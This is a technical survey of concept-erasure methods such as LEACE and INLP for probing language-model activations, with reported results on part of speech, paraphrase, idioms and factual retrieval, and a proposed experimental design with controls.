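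Because LEACE removes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer, which stops later layers from restoring the concept in linear form. This procedure is called concept scrubbing. The researcher can't simply fit an eraser to each layer of the original model and switch them all on together, since an edit at one layer changes the activations at all the layers after it. The erasers must be fitted in sequence:

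1. Collect the inputs to the first layer, fit LEACE to them, and apply it.
2. Run the first layer on the edited activations to get the inputs to the second.
3. Fit a new eraser to those inputs, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to measure the result. Scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column shows the score from predicting each token by its overall frequency, without context.

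| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

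Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and by 2.55 with SAL. Both erasers make part of speech linearly unreadable at every layer, so the extra 1.51 bits come from how SAL edits the activations, not from the loss of part of speech. SAL doesn't adjust for correlations between features, and this version also lacked the constant term that keeps the average activation unchanged. A researcher using only SAL would have estimated the model's reliance on part of speech at more than twice the LEACE figure.

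LEACE's figure may also be too high. A model that had lost all useful information about the context could still predict tokens from their frequencies, but three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE. They must have been making confident wrong predictions from activations unlike those in training. It is safest to treat 1.04 bits as an upper limit on how much LLaMA 7B's loss increases without linear access to part of speech, since a gentler eraser might remove that access with a smaller increase. The same caution applies to factual retrieval. If one eraser cuts retrieval by 40 points and another that makes the concept equally hard to recover cuts it by 10, at least 30 of the 40 points are due to the first eraser rather than the loss of the concept.

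Part of speech is a broad concept, and *LEACE* called for experiments on narrower ones. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, scrubbed grammar from small transformers that translated artificial English sentences into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences used them with indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole model translated 47.0% of these correctly, and a subnetwork that Kumon and Yanaka found by switching off some of its weights translated 91.4%. Erasing all phrase boundaries brought the subnetwork's accuracy close to zero. Erasing only the boundaries involved in describing indirect objects lowered accuracy less, though a model that followed the grammar strictly should have failed completely.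 They concluded that the subnetwork relies partly on some other cue.

They also checked whether word meanings had survived. A linear classifier on the subnetwork's last encoder layer translated every content word correctly in 87.9% of sentences before they erased phrase boundaries, and in 83.8% afterward. Sentence translation collapsed but word translation mostly survived, which is one half of a double dissociation between grammar and word meaning. The other half would need an edit that removes word meanings and spares grammar. The two tests also differ both in difficulty and in what they measure, because the classifier shows what the encoder's activations contain, while sentence translation depends on the whole model.

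Kumon and Yanaka's check for leftover grammar was less thorough. After erasure, a fresh linear probe almost never labelled every word in a sentence correctly, but this is a very strict measure. A probe that labelled 70% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get a ten-word sentence entirely right less than 3% of the time. They also inferred that nonlinear information must be negligible, which a linear probe can't establish. The near-total collapse in translation is better evidence that the model had little usable grammar left.

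### The 2025 comparison

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original BERT experiment with three erasers. They covered only dependency and the two versions of part of speech because the data for the other three properties was unavailable. The table gives the accuracy of predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before any edit.

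| Property | INLP | Random removal, same number as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties because removing random directions did more damage than the targeted edit. Mean projection and LEACE passed the control in every case. They removed one direction per label, between 12 and 45 in total, and removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher.

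The estimated effects were much smaller with LEACE. Erasing dependency lowered word prediction accuracy by 87 points in 2020, but by 7 with LEACE. Dependency had looked like the most important property, but with LEACE fine part of speech mattered about three times as much. The order of importance was the same when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid the word to be predicted. LEACE then lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 37.6% for fine part of speech, 48.2% for dependency and 50.4% for coarse part of speech.

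One of the original results did not replicate. In 2020, erasing fine-grained part of speech with INLP left accuracy at 12%, compared with 56% after removing random directions. In the replication, INLP removed 765 directions instead of 585, and accuracy under the random control fell to 5%, lower than after the targeted edit. Whether a property passed the control therefore depended on how many rounds INLP ran. Most of the comparison uses single runs, but the differences between LEACE and its random control, from 4 to 23 points, are probably too large to be noise.

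The newer methods also did better when the correct labels were given back. Accuracy returned to between 96.6% and 96.8% with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87.1% for dependency with INLP. Elazar and colleagues found that the label and the retraining add 3 or 4 points even for an undamaged model, so full recovery would be 97% or 98% rather than the original 94.1%. Mean projection and LEACE come close to that, while INLP falls about 10 points short on dependency.

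### When a probe learns the wrong feature

INLP removes too much partly because it runs for many rounds, but even its first round can go wrong. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for a concept may also give weight to the part of the activation that holds information needed for the task. This can happen even under conditions that should favour INLP, where the concept sits in a separate part that predicts its label perfectly.

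A small example shows why. Let the first number in an activation carry the concept and the second carry what the task needs, with these four activations equally common:

| Concept | Activations |
|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1) and (3, −1) |
| Absent | (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) |

The sign of the first number always gives the concept. The second number is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whether or not the concept is present, so it can't predict the concept on its own. However, INLP often uses a support vector machine as its probe, which finds the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. With a boundary based only on the first number, the nearest examples are at a distance of 1. With one based on the sum of the two numbers, every example is at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, so the probe uses the sum.

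INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). The activations become (0, 0) and (2, −2) where the concept is present, and (0, 0) and (−2, 2) where it is absent. The second number is now 0 in half of the examples, and another round of INLP makes it 0 in the rest. The accuracy of a later layer that uses only the second number then falls to chance, so amnesic probing would wrongly suggest that the layer relied on the concept.

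Kumar and colleagues showed this in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so using it would not help them, and then applied INLP. In one test, the task was to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used to fit INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

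Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested this on artificial data where the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time. When the classifier's accuracy had just begun to drop, changing the concept in the input moved its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. The partial edit had mixed the concept into the feature that the classifier used.

Neither of the controls in amnesic probing reliably detects this mistake. The first removes a few random directions, which are unlikely to overlap with the task's features, so the random edit does little harm and the targeted edit looks meaningful by comparison. The second gives back the concept label and retrains the classifier. If the concept and task labels agree on 80% of examples, the retrained classifier can score 80% from the concept label alone, which looks like a partial recovery. Kumar and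 colleagues recommend running the eraser on a classifier that is known not to use the concept. If its accuracy falls, the eraser is removing something other than the concept.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned their models or trained classifiers on them for a specific task. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested erasers on BERT without task-specific training. The task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits targeted the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave the number of the noun just before the blank, "keys", unchanged. To see what each edit did, the researchers trained separate validation probes on unedited activations, using data in which the two properties were independent.

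Completeness measures how close the probe's output for the target property comes to what the edit intended. After a perfect erasure, the probe should give every value the same probability. If the property has k values, then

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. With two values, a probe that gives "plural" a probability of 75% has δ = 0.25 and completeness of 0.5.

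Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the probe's output for the other property:

selectivity = 1 − δ′/m

where δ′ is the same kind of distance, now between the probabilities before and after the edit, and m is the largest distance possible from the starting point. If the probability that "keys" is plural drops from 80% to 60%, then δ′ = 0.2, m = 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75. Both scores are averages over many sentences.

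Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, or 2CS/(C + S). It is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing scores low despite its perfect selectivity.

Canby and colleagues compared two erasers, INLP and RLACE, with four counterfactual methods, which switch grammatical number between singular and plural instead of erasing it. AlterRep does this with INLP's linear classifiers, while FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe. A counterfactual edit is complete if the validation probe then assigns probability 1 to the new value. The scores below are for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

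| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

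The erasers were the least reliable in nearly every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more.

Completeness can be low after the concept has been erased, because the measure penalises confident predictions even when they carry no information. Suppose that after an edit the validation probe gives "plural" a 90% probability for half of the sentences and 10% for the other half, and that both halves have the same mix of singular and plural subjects. The probe's predictions are then unrelated to the subject's number and would be right half the time. But δ is 0.4 for every sentence, so completeness is only 0.2.

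The later layers of the language model, like the validation probe, have never been trained on edited activations. If they process an edited activation as strongly plural, the model will have the wrong grammatical number for some subjects rather than none, and a lower score might come from those errors instead of the missing information. Canby and colleagues attribute the difficulty to erasure itself, because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so nobody can collect natural activations that show what an ideal erasure should produce.

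Paraphrase has the same difficulty, since two questions either match or don't. It would be useful to supplement erasure with a counterfactual edit that moves the activation of a matching pair to where non-matching pairs usually lie. Another option is activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one input to another. Barez and colleagues explain that patching tests whether some information is enough to produce a behaviour, whereas amnesic probing tests what happens without it.

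### Which criticisms still apply

LEACE, SAL and mean projection address Kumar's point about the boundary by working from class averages, which are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in the four-activation example. Mean projection removes the first number of each activation and keeps the second. LEACE turns each activation (x1, x2) into (−x2, x2), which also keeps the second number. None of the three methods needs repeated rounds.

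They don't solve the problem of correlated concepts. If the second number were usually 1 when the concept was present, it would become part of the difference between the averages, and the eraser would alter it too. Holstege and colleagues preserve the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label, and the task-conditional version of LEACE removes the concept within groups. Each helps only with correlations that the researcher has labeled. For paraphrase, the obvious correlation is with word overlap, which researchers can address by balancing the sample before erasing anything.

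Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, and its theorem does not guarantee high completeness. The theorem covers the average loss of linear probes trained after erasure. It does not limit how confidently a probe trained before erasure, or an existing layer of the model, can misclassify an individual activation. However, the 2025 comparison shows that LEACE changes activations less than INLP does, which should reduce this problem.

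A harder test is to compare an erasure's effect with a known answer. In *LIBERTy*, GPT-4o wrote posts by imaginary patients from a list of symptoms, then rewrote them with one symptom changed and the rest of the story fixed. The change in a model's diagnosis between the two versions was the reference effect for that symptom. LEACE estimated the same effects by erasing the symptom from the model's activations. Its average error was 0.65, where 0 is perfect, and it ranked two effects by size correctly only 46% of the time, which is about chance. The best method, which searched GPT-4o's other posts for a similar one with the symptom changed, had an error of 0.36 and ranked the effects correctly 75% of the time. The only method that did worse than LEACE on these data used a language model to rewrite the posts.

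Correlations between symptoms may be part of the explanation. Each disease in the data causes several symptoms, so erasing one can remove some of the evidence for the others. LEACE did better at the cruder task of identifying which symptoms mattered most. For one model, two of its top three symptoms were among the three that had the most effect. This suggests that an erasure result is evidence that a concept matters, but a much less reliable guide to the exact size of its effect.

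### Controls for an erasure experiment

The oldest control, removing random directions, should remove as many directions as the real edit and be repeated with several different draws. It works best for erasers that remove few directions. With INLP, the control can do so much damage that it would hide any real effect. With LEACE, it can do too little damage to be a fair comparison. For example, LLaMA 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 17 random directions hold about 0.4% of their variance on average. The directions that separate nouns from verbs may well hold much more, so removing them could do more harm simply because the edit is larger.

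A second control should therefore match the size of the edit. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE moves each activation a certain distance along d, the difference between the class means. The researcher can move the activation exactly as far along a random direction u instead, where u has length 1:

h′ = h − [a·(h − m)/(a·d)] ‖d‖ u

Here a is the best least-squares probe and m is the mean activation, as in the LEACE formula. This edit disturbs the model by the same amount but leaves the concept readable. If it lowers factual retrieval as much as LEACE does, the size of the disturbance is enough to explain the loss.

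Random directions also differ from real concepts because the model has no particular use for them. The researcher should therefore also erase an unrelated concept that is about as easy to read, such as whether a question is in the past tense, after checking that it doesn't predict the paraphrase label. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT at each layer and used five tasks to check that the effects were specific. Eight of the 11 checks passed. The effects on activations were far larger than those of the random control, but the effects on tasks were inconsistent, which a random control alone would not have shown. Erasing negation at layer 6 reduced accuracy on a test of negation from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other layers improved the score.

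The last control is to train new probes after the edit, at the edited layer and every later layer. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. Newly trained probes were as accurate as before, at 89.3%, because they could use larger weights to compensate. Reusing an old probe might have made the information seem to be gone. The same study used separate examples to fit the eraser, train the probe and test the probe.

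If retrieval survives the erasure but probes at later layers find the concept again, the experiment hasn't shown that the model doesn't need the concept. The natural next step is to erase it at every layer and apply the random and size-matched edits at every layer too. If retrieval falls even though the concept returns, the result can still be evidence that the model uses the concept, as it was for the astronomy model, provided the control edits reduce retrieval less.

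## Erasing paraphrase and word relations, then testing factual retrieval

No published study appears to erase the paraphrase relation inside a running language model and then score the model's answers to factual prompts. In the nearest attempt, *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (October 2026) fitted LEACE to a paraphrase label on factual prompts. They tested whether the right fact could still be identified from the edited activations, but not whether the model could still produce it. Other researchers have edited word relations or idioms and scored the model's output, or have traced why a model retrieves a fact from one wording but not from another.

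### Matching facts after erasing a paraphrase label

Grant and Wang took 500 facts from CounterFact, fitted the eraser on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. They represented each prompt by averaging its tokens' activations about two thirds of the way through the model. To score retrieval, they compared each prompt with the average activation of every fact that had the same relation, and counted a success when the prompt's own fact was closest. For example, a prompt about where Selma Kurz worked had to be closer to other wordings of that fact than to facts about where other people worked.

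In all eight models, accuracy was the same to one decimal place with and without LEACE, ranging from 43.1% in GPT-2 to 81.3% in OLMo 2 7B. This fits the idea that a fact's identity doesn't depend on the paraphrase label, but it is weak evidence. LEACE removes only one direction for a yes-or-no label, and losing one of 768 to 4,096 dimensions will hardly affect a comparison that uses all of them. Grant and Wang don't report how well a probe could predict the label before the edit, so LEACE may have had little to remove. The model's later layers also never processed the edited activations.

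Much bigger edits did change the result. Grant and Wang looked for the directions along which paraphrases of the same fact differ least. Keeping only the 20 most stable directions raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 81.6%, while keeping 20 random directions lowered it to 51.2%. Keeping the 20 directions with the most overall variation gave the lowest accuracy, 30.5%. Most of the variation in these activations therefore makes the fact harder to identify, and differences in wording probably account for a large part of that variation.

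They also made the opposite edit while three models were running, removing the 20 directions along which paraphrases differ most. The share of prompts for which Mistral 7B produced the right fact fell from 46.7% to 0%, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 47.3% to 4.7%. Removing random directions barely changed either score. GPT-2's score started at only 15% and fell to 2% when the paraphrase directions were removed and to 7.5% when random directions were removed.

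The edit probably damaged much more than information about wording, so this result is not good evidence that the models need that information to retrieve facts. In Mistral 7B, the edit changed next-token probabilities by a median of 7.1 nats (a unit for how far two distributions differ), compared with 0.003 for random directions. A change that large would disrupt almost any text the model wrote, factual or not. The random directions were also a poor control, because ordinary activations varied 2.5 to 6.6 times as much along the directions in the real edit.

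### Editing the relations between words

A prompt's meaning includes the relation it asks about, such as what something is made of. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) presented CALM, a framework for editing a model's representation of such relations and measuring how its answers change. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on fill-in-the-blank prompts for 14 relations, including "is a", "part of", "made of" and "used for", from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. One prompt for "is a" reads "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", and the expected answer is "device".

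They trained a probe for each relation, using a small neural network with two hidden layers. Its input combined two activations from the model's last layer, one for the blank and one for a candidate word. The probe learned to tell the right word from an answer to a different prompt about the same relation. The researchers then followed the probe's gradient to find an edit that would make it report that the relation was absent:

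h′ = h − ε sign(∇L)

Here L is the probe's loss when the target is "absent", and sign turns each number in the gradient into 1 or −1. Every number in the activation therefore moves by ε, which they set to 0.1. At ε = 0.3, even random edits did considerable damage, and below 0.1, edits changed very few predictions. They put the blank's half of the edited vector back into the model and recorded the model's new predictions. They also tried a version that takes 40 smaller steps within the same limit.

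Each prompt went through 14 edits, one for each relation. A competent model, by their definition, should change its predictions when the edit targets the relation in the prompt, and keep them after the other 13 edits. Let c be the share of predictions that change after the relevant edit, and s the average share that stay the same after the others. Then

competence = (c + 13s)/14

BERT's average competence score was 0.381 and RoBERTa's was 0.334. Davies and colleagues compare these scores with 0.071 for a model that uses every relation equally. BERT scored higher on 12 of the 14 tasks, although both models' average accuracy was about 31%. On the other two tasks, RoBERTa was both more competent and substantially more accurate. Across all 14 tasks, the differences between the models in competence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.51 (p = 0.064).

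The baseline makes these scores look better than they are. A model would score 0.071, or 1/14, if every edit replaced all its predictions. If every edit replaced half of them, the model would still be using all the relations equally, but it would score 0.5. A model that ignored every edit would score 0.93. The relation the prompt asks about can contribute at most 0.071 to the average competence score, so the average can't show whether editing that relation had more effect than editing the others.

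The formula implies that for BERT to score 0.381, s must be between 0.33 and 0.41, whatever the value of c. Editing a relation that the prompt didn't ask about therefore changed roughly 60% to 67% of BERT's predictions. Davies and colleagues suggest that the models rely partly on spurious word associations, which could explain why rewording a prompt often changes their answers. But the edits may also have altered information that they weren't meant to change. Canby and colleagues later tested this method on grammatical number in BERT's last layer and measured a selectivity of only 0.40.

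The results for the relevant relation are also hard to interpret. The probe classifies whether a particular word fits a particular blank, so making it output "absent" may simply push the activation away from the correct answer. Because the edit sets the relation to another value, it gives the model wrong information instead of none. No later layer can rebuild the relation after an edit to the last layer, but by then the model has already mostly retrieved the fact. CALM therefore provides evidence about how two models turn word relations into answers, but it didn't edit the relation between two wordings of a prompt.

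### Idioms translated by meaning or word for word

Idioms come closer to testing meaning against wording. A translation model can't work out from the individual words that "see eye to eye" means "agree", so it has to learn the meaning of the whole phrase. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied models that translate English into seven European languages. The models translated figuratively used idioms word for word in 76% to 82% of cases and paraphrased them in the rest.

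Dankers and colleagues labelled the translations automatically. They counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal version of one of the idiom's key words, and otherwise as a paraphrase, whether or not it was correct. Native or near-native speakers agreed with 75% to 88% of the paraphrase labels, depending on the language. The researchers then used INLP with 50 classifiers to remove the difference between idioms the model would paraphrase and those it would translate word for word. They edited the idiom's tokens at five levels of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence.

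After the edit, many translations became word-for-word. The Dutch model had correctly translated "we don't see eye to eye" as a disagreement, but now its translation mentioned eyes. The table shows the average percentage of each idiom's paraphrases that became word-for-word translations. The second row is a baseline in which INLP removed information about whether the idiom's words were common or rare.

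| Property erased | Dutch | German | Swedish | Danish | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased or word for word | 36 | 33 | 27 | 32 | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Word frequency | 34 | 33 | 27 | 27 | 30 | 34 | 30 |

Erasing word frequency worked almost as well, with an average of 31% against 35%, and no difference in German and Swedish. Dankers and colleagues conclude that idiomatic translations are brittle, which seems right. The similar averages also mean that most of the effect can't be credited to the erased label. INLP may be partly responsible, since Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that it alters BERT far more than LEACE or mean projection does. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would show whether the gaps of 7 to 10 points in French and Spanish reflect something specific to idioms.

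The label is also a problem because it describes what the model was about to write. An eraser fitted to this label may remove information about which translation the model will produce but leave information about the idiom intact.

### Facts tied to one wording

Models often retrieve a fact when prompted with one wording but not another. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) trained a model to memorise statements and found that it could complete 98% of them, but only 95% with an added ellipsis. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 recent models on four datasets and still found many cases in which a model answered one paraphrase correctly and failed on others, even with no randomness in how it chose its words. Average accuracy hides this inconsistency, so the study also measured how often answers changed across paraphrases.

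Retrieving a stored fact seems to depend heavily on the final words of the prompt. *User as Engram* (2026) wrote four facts into a model's memory, each with one trigger phrase, and tested five other phrasings of each trigger. The model answered correctly in half of the 20 cases, mostly when the new phrasing ended in the same words as the trigger. Writing each fact in with all five phrasings raised the score to 100%.

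In October 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee investigated the cause in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained the other on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including a question and an instruction. In the second stage, they gave both copies identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

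Both copies learned the new facts. When the prompt was "The capital of X is", they gave the right answer 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", an exact form neither copy had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts left its score at 0%.

Jang and colleagues used activation patching to see what was missing. They ran the failing prompt, replaced the activation of its last token with one from a prompt that worked, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the copy trained on statements gave the right capital after patching at layer 4.

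| Source of the patched activation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.0% |
| Statement about the same country's capital | 96.3% |
| Statement about a different country's capital | 95.1% |
| Statement about a currency | 94.6% |
| Statement about a population | 92.8% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% |

An activation from a prompt about another country restored the correct capital almost as often as one from the same country. The other country's activation can't have supplied the answer. The original country's name was still in the prompt, so later layers could presumably use it to look up the capital once the last token was in a suitable state. Patching from the failing prompt to the working one reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect on the failing prompt.

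Most of the restoring effect came from how the prompt ended. Jang and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", prompts unrelated to capitals. Adding this one direction to the failing prompt's last activation let the model use facts it had learned, raising accuracy from 0% to 92.1%. When they instead removed it from a vector that had restored retrieval, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

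A prompt's meaning poorly predicted whether it would be answered correctly. "X's capital is" means the same as the training statement, but the copy trained on statements answered it correctly only 3.9% of the time. Across 15 forms, average accuracy was 2% for those that shared one final token with the statement, 42% for two, 59% for three and 97% for four. The word "capital" also helped. "- Capital of X is" scored 94.8%, while "The seat of government of X is", which ends in the same three tokens, scored 35.9%.

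Earlier practice with other forms didn't train the second copy to handle paraphrases in general either. It scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is". The practice mainly helped with forms that shared word pairs with the practiced ones, and it helped even when the practice facts were wrong. After training that paired countries with the wrong capitals, the average score on two new forms was 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone.

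These are small models that learned invented facts during brief training. A large model is trained on many wordings of a common fact and may store it in a way that depends less on any of them. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is only somewhat larger, scored 60.3% on the list form with no practice in the first stage. Removing the punctuation direction from its restoring vector left accuracy at 94.4%. Still, the study shows that a purely surface feature can cause what looks like a failure of memory. An eraser fitted to paraphrase labels could accidentally remove such a feature and cause the same failure.

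### A direct test

A direct test would erase the paraphrase relation, run the rest of the model, and score its answers to the same factual question in several wordings. Each input would contain an opening question without its answer, followed by the question to complete. The steps would be:

1. **Choose facts and wordings.** Pick facts that the model usually gets right in one standard wording, and write several other wordings that the same answer completes. Vary how the prompts end, so that the ending doesn't predict which ones are paraphrases.

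2. **Check that a match helps.** Before any edit, compare accuracy when the opening question is a paraphrase of the second and when it isn't. If the two scores are the same, the model may not be using the match at all, and erasing it should do nothing.

3. **Fit the eraser.** Use pairs of fact prompts with balanced lexical overlap, from relations that won't appear in the test, and measure leakage.

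4. **Score the edited model.** Run the same questions with the paraphrase eraser and with control edits, including random directions and shuffled labels.

5. **Erase a surface feature.** Repeat the test with an eraser for something like whether the prompt ends in "is" or a colon. Without this half of the experiment, there can be no double dissociation.

Two scores are needed because a model can lose its ability to handle new wordings and still retrieve the fact. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in the standard wording. Consistency is the share of reworded questions that get the same answer as the standard wording, right or wrong. If the model completes "Selma Kurz was employed in" with "Vienna", and gives "Vienna", "Vienna", "Berlin" and "Paris" for four rewordings, it is accurate on this fact but its consistency is 50%.

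General damage to the model also lowers consistency. If each wording has an independent 80% chance of getting the right answer, and wrong answers never coincide, two wordings will agree 64% of the time. If damage lowers the chance to 60%, they will agree only 36% of the time, so consistency falls by 28 points when accuracy falls by 20. A fair comparison therefore uses a control edit that lowers accuracy by the same amount. Severe damage can also make consistency misleadingly high, since a model that answers "Paris" to every question is perfectly consistent.

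| Result | What it would suggest | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither score falls | The model can retrieve facts without the paraphrase relation | The relation survives in nonlinear form; later layers rebuild it; the edit came after retrieval; the model never used the relation in these prompts |
| Consistency alone falls | The relation helps the model treat different wordings alike, but it isn't needed for a familiar wording | Reworded prompts were already harder, so any damage affects them first; the eraser removed lexical overlap or the way prompts end |
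| Both fall | Retrieval depends on meaning that the wordings share | Collateral damage; the eraser removed the subject, the relation or the answer; later layers can't process the edited activations |

A drop in consistency alone would be the most informative result, because general damage should usually reduce accuracy too. The main worry would be that reworded questions are harder. To check this, the researcher could compare them with standard-wording questions about other facts that the model answers correctly about as often. If the edit hurts performance more on the reworded questions, difficulty can't explain the whole effect.

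If both scores fall, the researcher needs to find out what else the edit destroyed. They could use probes to test whether the last token still carries the subject and the relation, and have the model continue ordinary text to check for general damage. After the collapse that Grant and Wang produced, Mistral 7B would fail this second check. If neither score falls, the next step is to apply a stronger eraser at more layers.

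The two copies of Pythia from the October study would be a good test of the whole procedure. They learned the same facts equally well, but the copy trained only on statements depends much more on how the prompt ends. Erasing the difference between "is" and a colon should therefore disturb retrieval more in that copy. If an experiment doesn't show this difference, the same method shouldn't be trusted on a model whose dependence on wording is unknown.

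### From sentence pairs to fact prompts

Ordinary factual prompts each contain a single sentence, so an eraser fitted to an existing paraphrase dataset would have no sentence pair to work on. This is true even if the model handles rewordings very well, and it rules out what would otherwise be an easier approach.

Paraphrase labels apply to sentence pairs. LEACE's theorem holds whatever the two labels stand for, although *LIBERTy* calls erasure "ill-defined" for concepts that have no "absent" value. A linear eraser may still have only a weak signal to remove. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* used LEACE on BERT to erase entailment, the relation in which one sentence implies another, and measured how much this reduced the distance between activations for inputs that differed only slightly. At layer 11, erasing entailment reduced these distances by 3.1%, compared with 9.9% for negation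 and 6.8% for sentiment. At layer 3, the reduction was only 0.1%. Paraphrase is entailment in both directions, so its linear signal might be similarly weak.

An eraser that finds no concept in a prompt can still change its activation. LEACE measures each activation relative to m, the mean of the data used to fit it. If factual prompts have a different mean, m_f, the average edit to them is

−[a·(m_f − m)/(a·d)] d

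where a is the probe's weight vector and d is the difference between the two class means, as before. Suppose the probe's score a·h averages 1 for paraphrases, −1 for other pairs and 0 overall, so that a·d = 2. If factual prompts average 5, perhaps because they are shorter or stop in the middle of a sentence, the eraser will move them by −2.5d on average. That is two and a half times the gap between paraphrases and other pairs. In effect the eraser is steering the model, and a drop in retrieval might have nothing to do with paraphrase.

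Grant and Wang found that a subspace learned from one kind of text can work badly on another. Average matching accuracy was 81.6% with the 20 stable directions learned from CounterFact, but 55.9% with directions from the Microsoft news pairs, 57.1% with those from Quora questions and 59.8% with those from PAWS. Twenty random directions scored 51.2%, so the directions from other datasets lost most of the benefit. This suggests that paraphrase pairs from news or Quora are a poor substitute for pairs of factual prompts, although these subspaces were not concept erasers.

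*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It applied LEACE erasers to document embeddings from domains other than the ones used to fit them, and found no overall harm on legal and news retrieval tasks or on eight tests of semantic similarity. But these tests compare embeddings with one another, and moving all of them by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. A language model's later layers are trained on activations in a certain range, so a shared shift can substantially affect their output.

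The simplest way to remove the shift is to replace m with m_f in the eraser's formula. The average edit to the factual prompts is then zero, and the eraser removes only the variation that the probe detects among them. That variation may still reflect length or punctuation, so the researcher should check what it correlates with. Another useful control adds the average shift to every prompt and removes nothing. If this lowers retrieval as much as the original eraser did, the mismatch between the two kinds of text is enough to explain the result.

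## Removing meaning or form from sentence representations

A paraphrase label applies to a pair of sentences, so another approach is to find a vector that represents a single sentence's meaning and remove it from that sentence's activation. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) does this for meaning and, separately, for syntax (grammatical structure). Most of its results come from DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters.

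### Vectors for meaning and syntax

Acevedo and colleagues' method relies on averaging. If many sentences share one property and differ in everything else, the average of their activations should keep what they share, while the differences mostly cancel out. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) had already used this idea with GPT-2 in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*. They averaged the activations of artificial sentences with the same structure, and a linear model could predict parts of speech from the average but not features of meaning, such as a word's semantic category. They treated whatever remained after subtracting this average as meaning. Acevedo and colleagues instead gave meaning its own vector by averaging translations.

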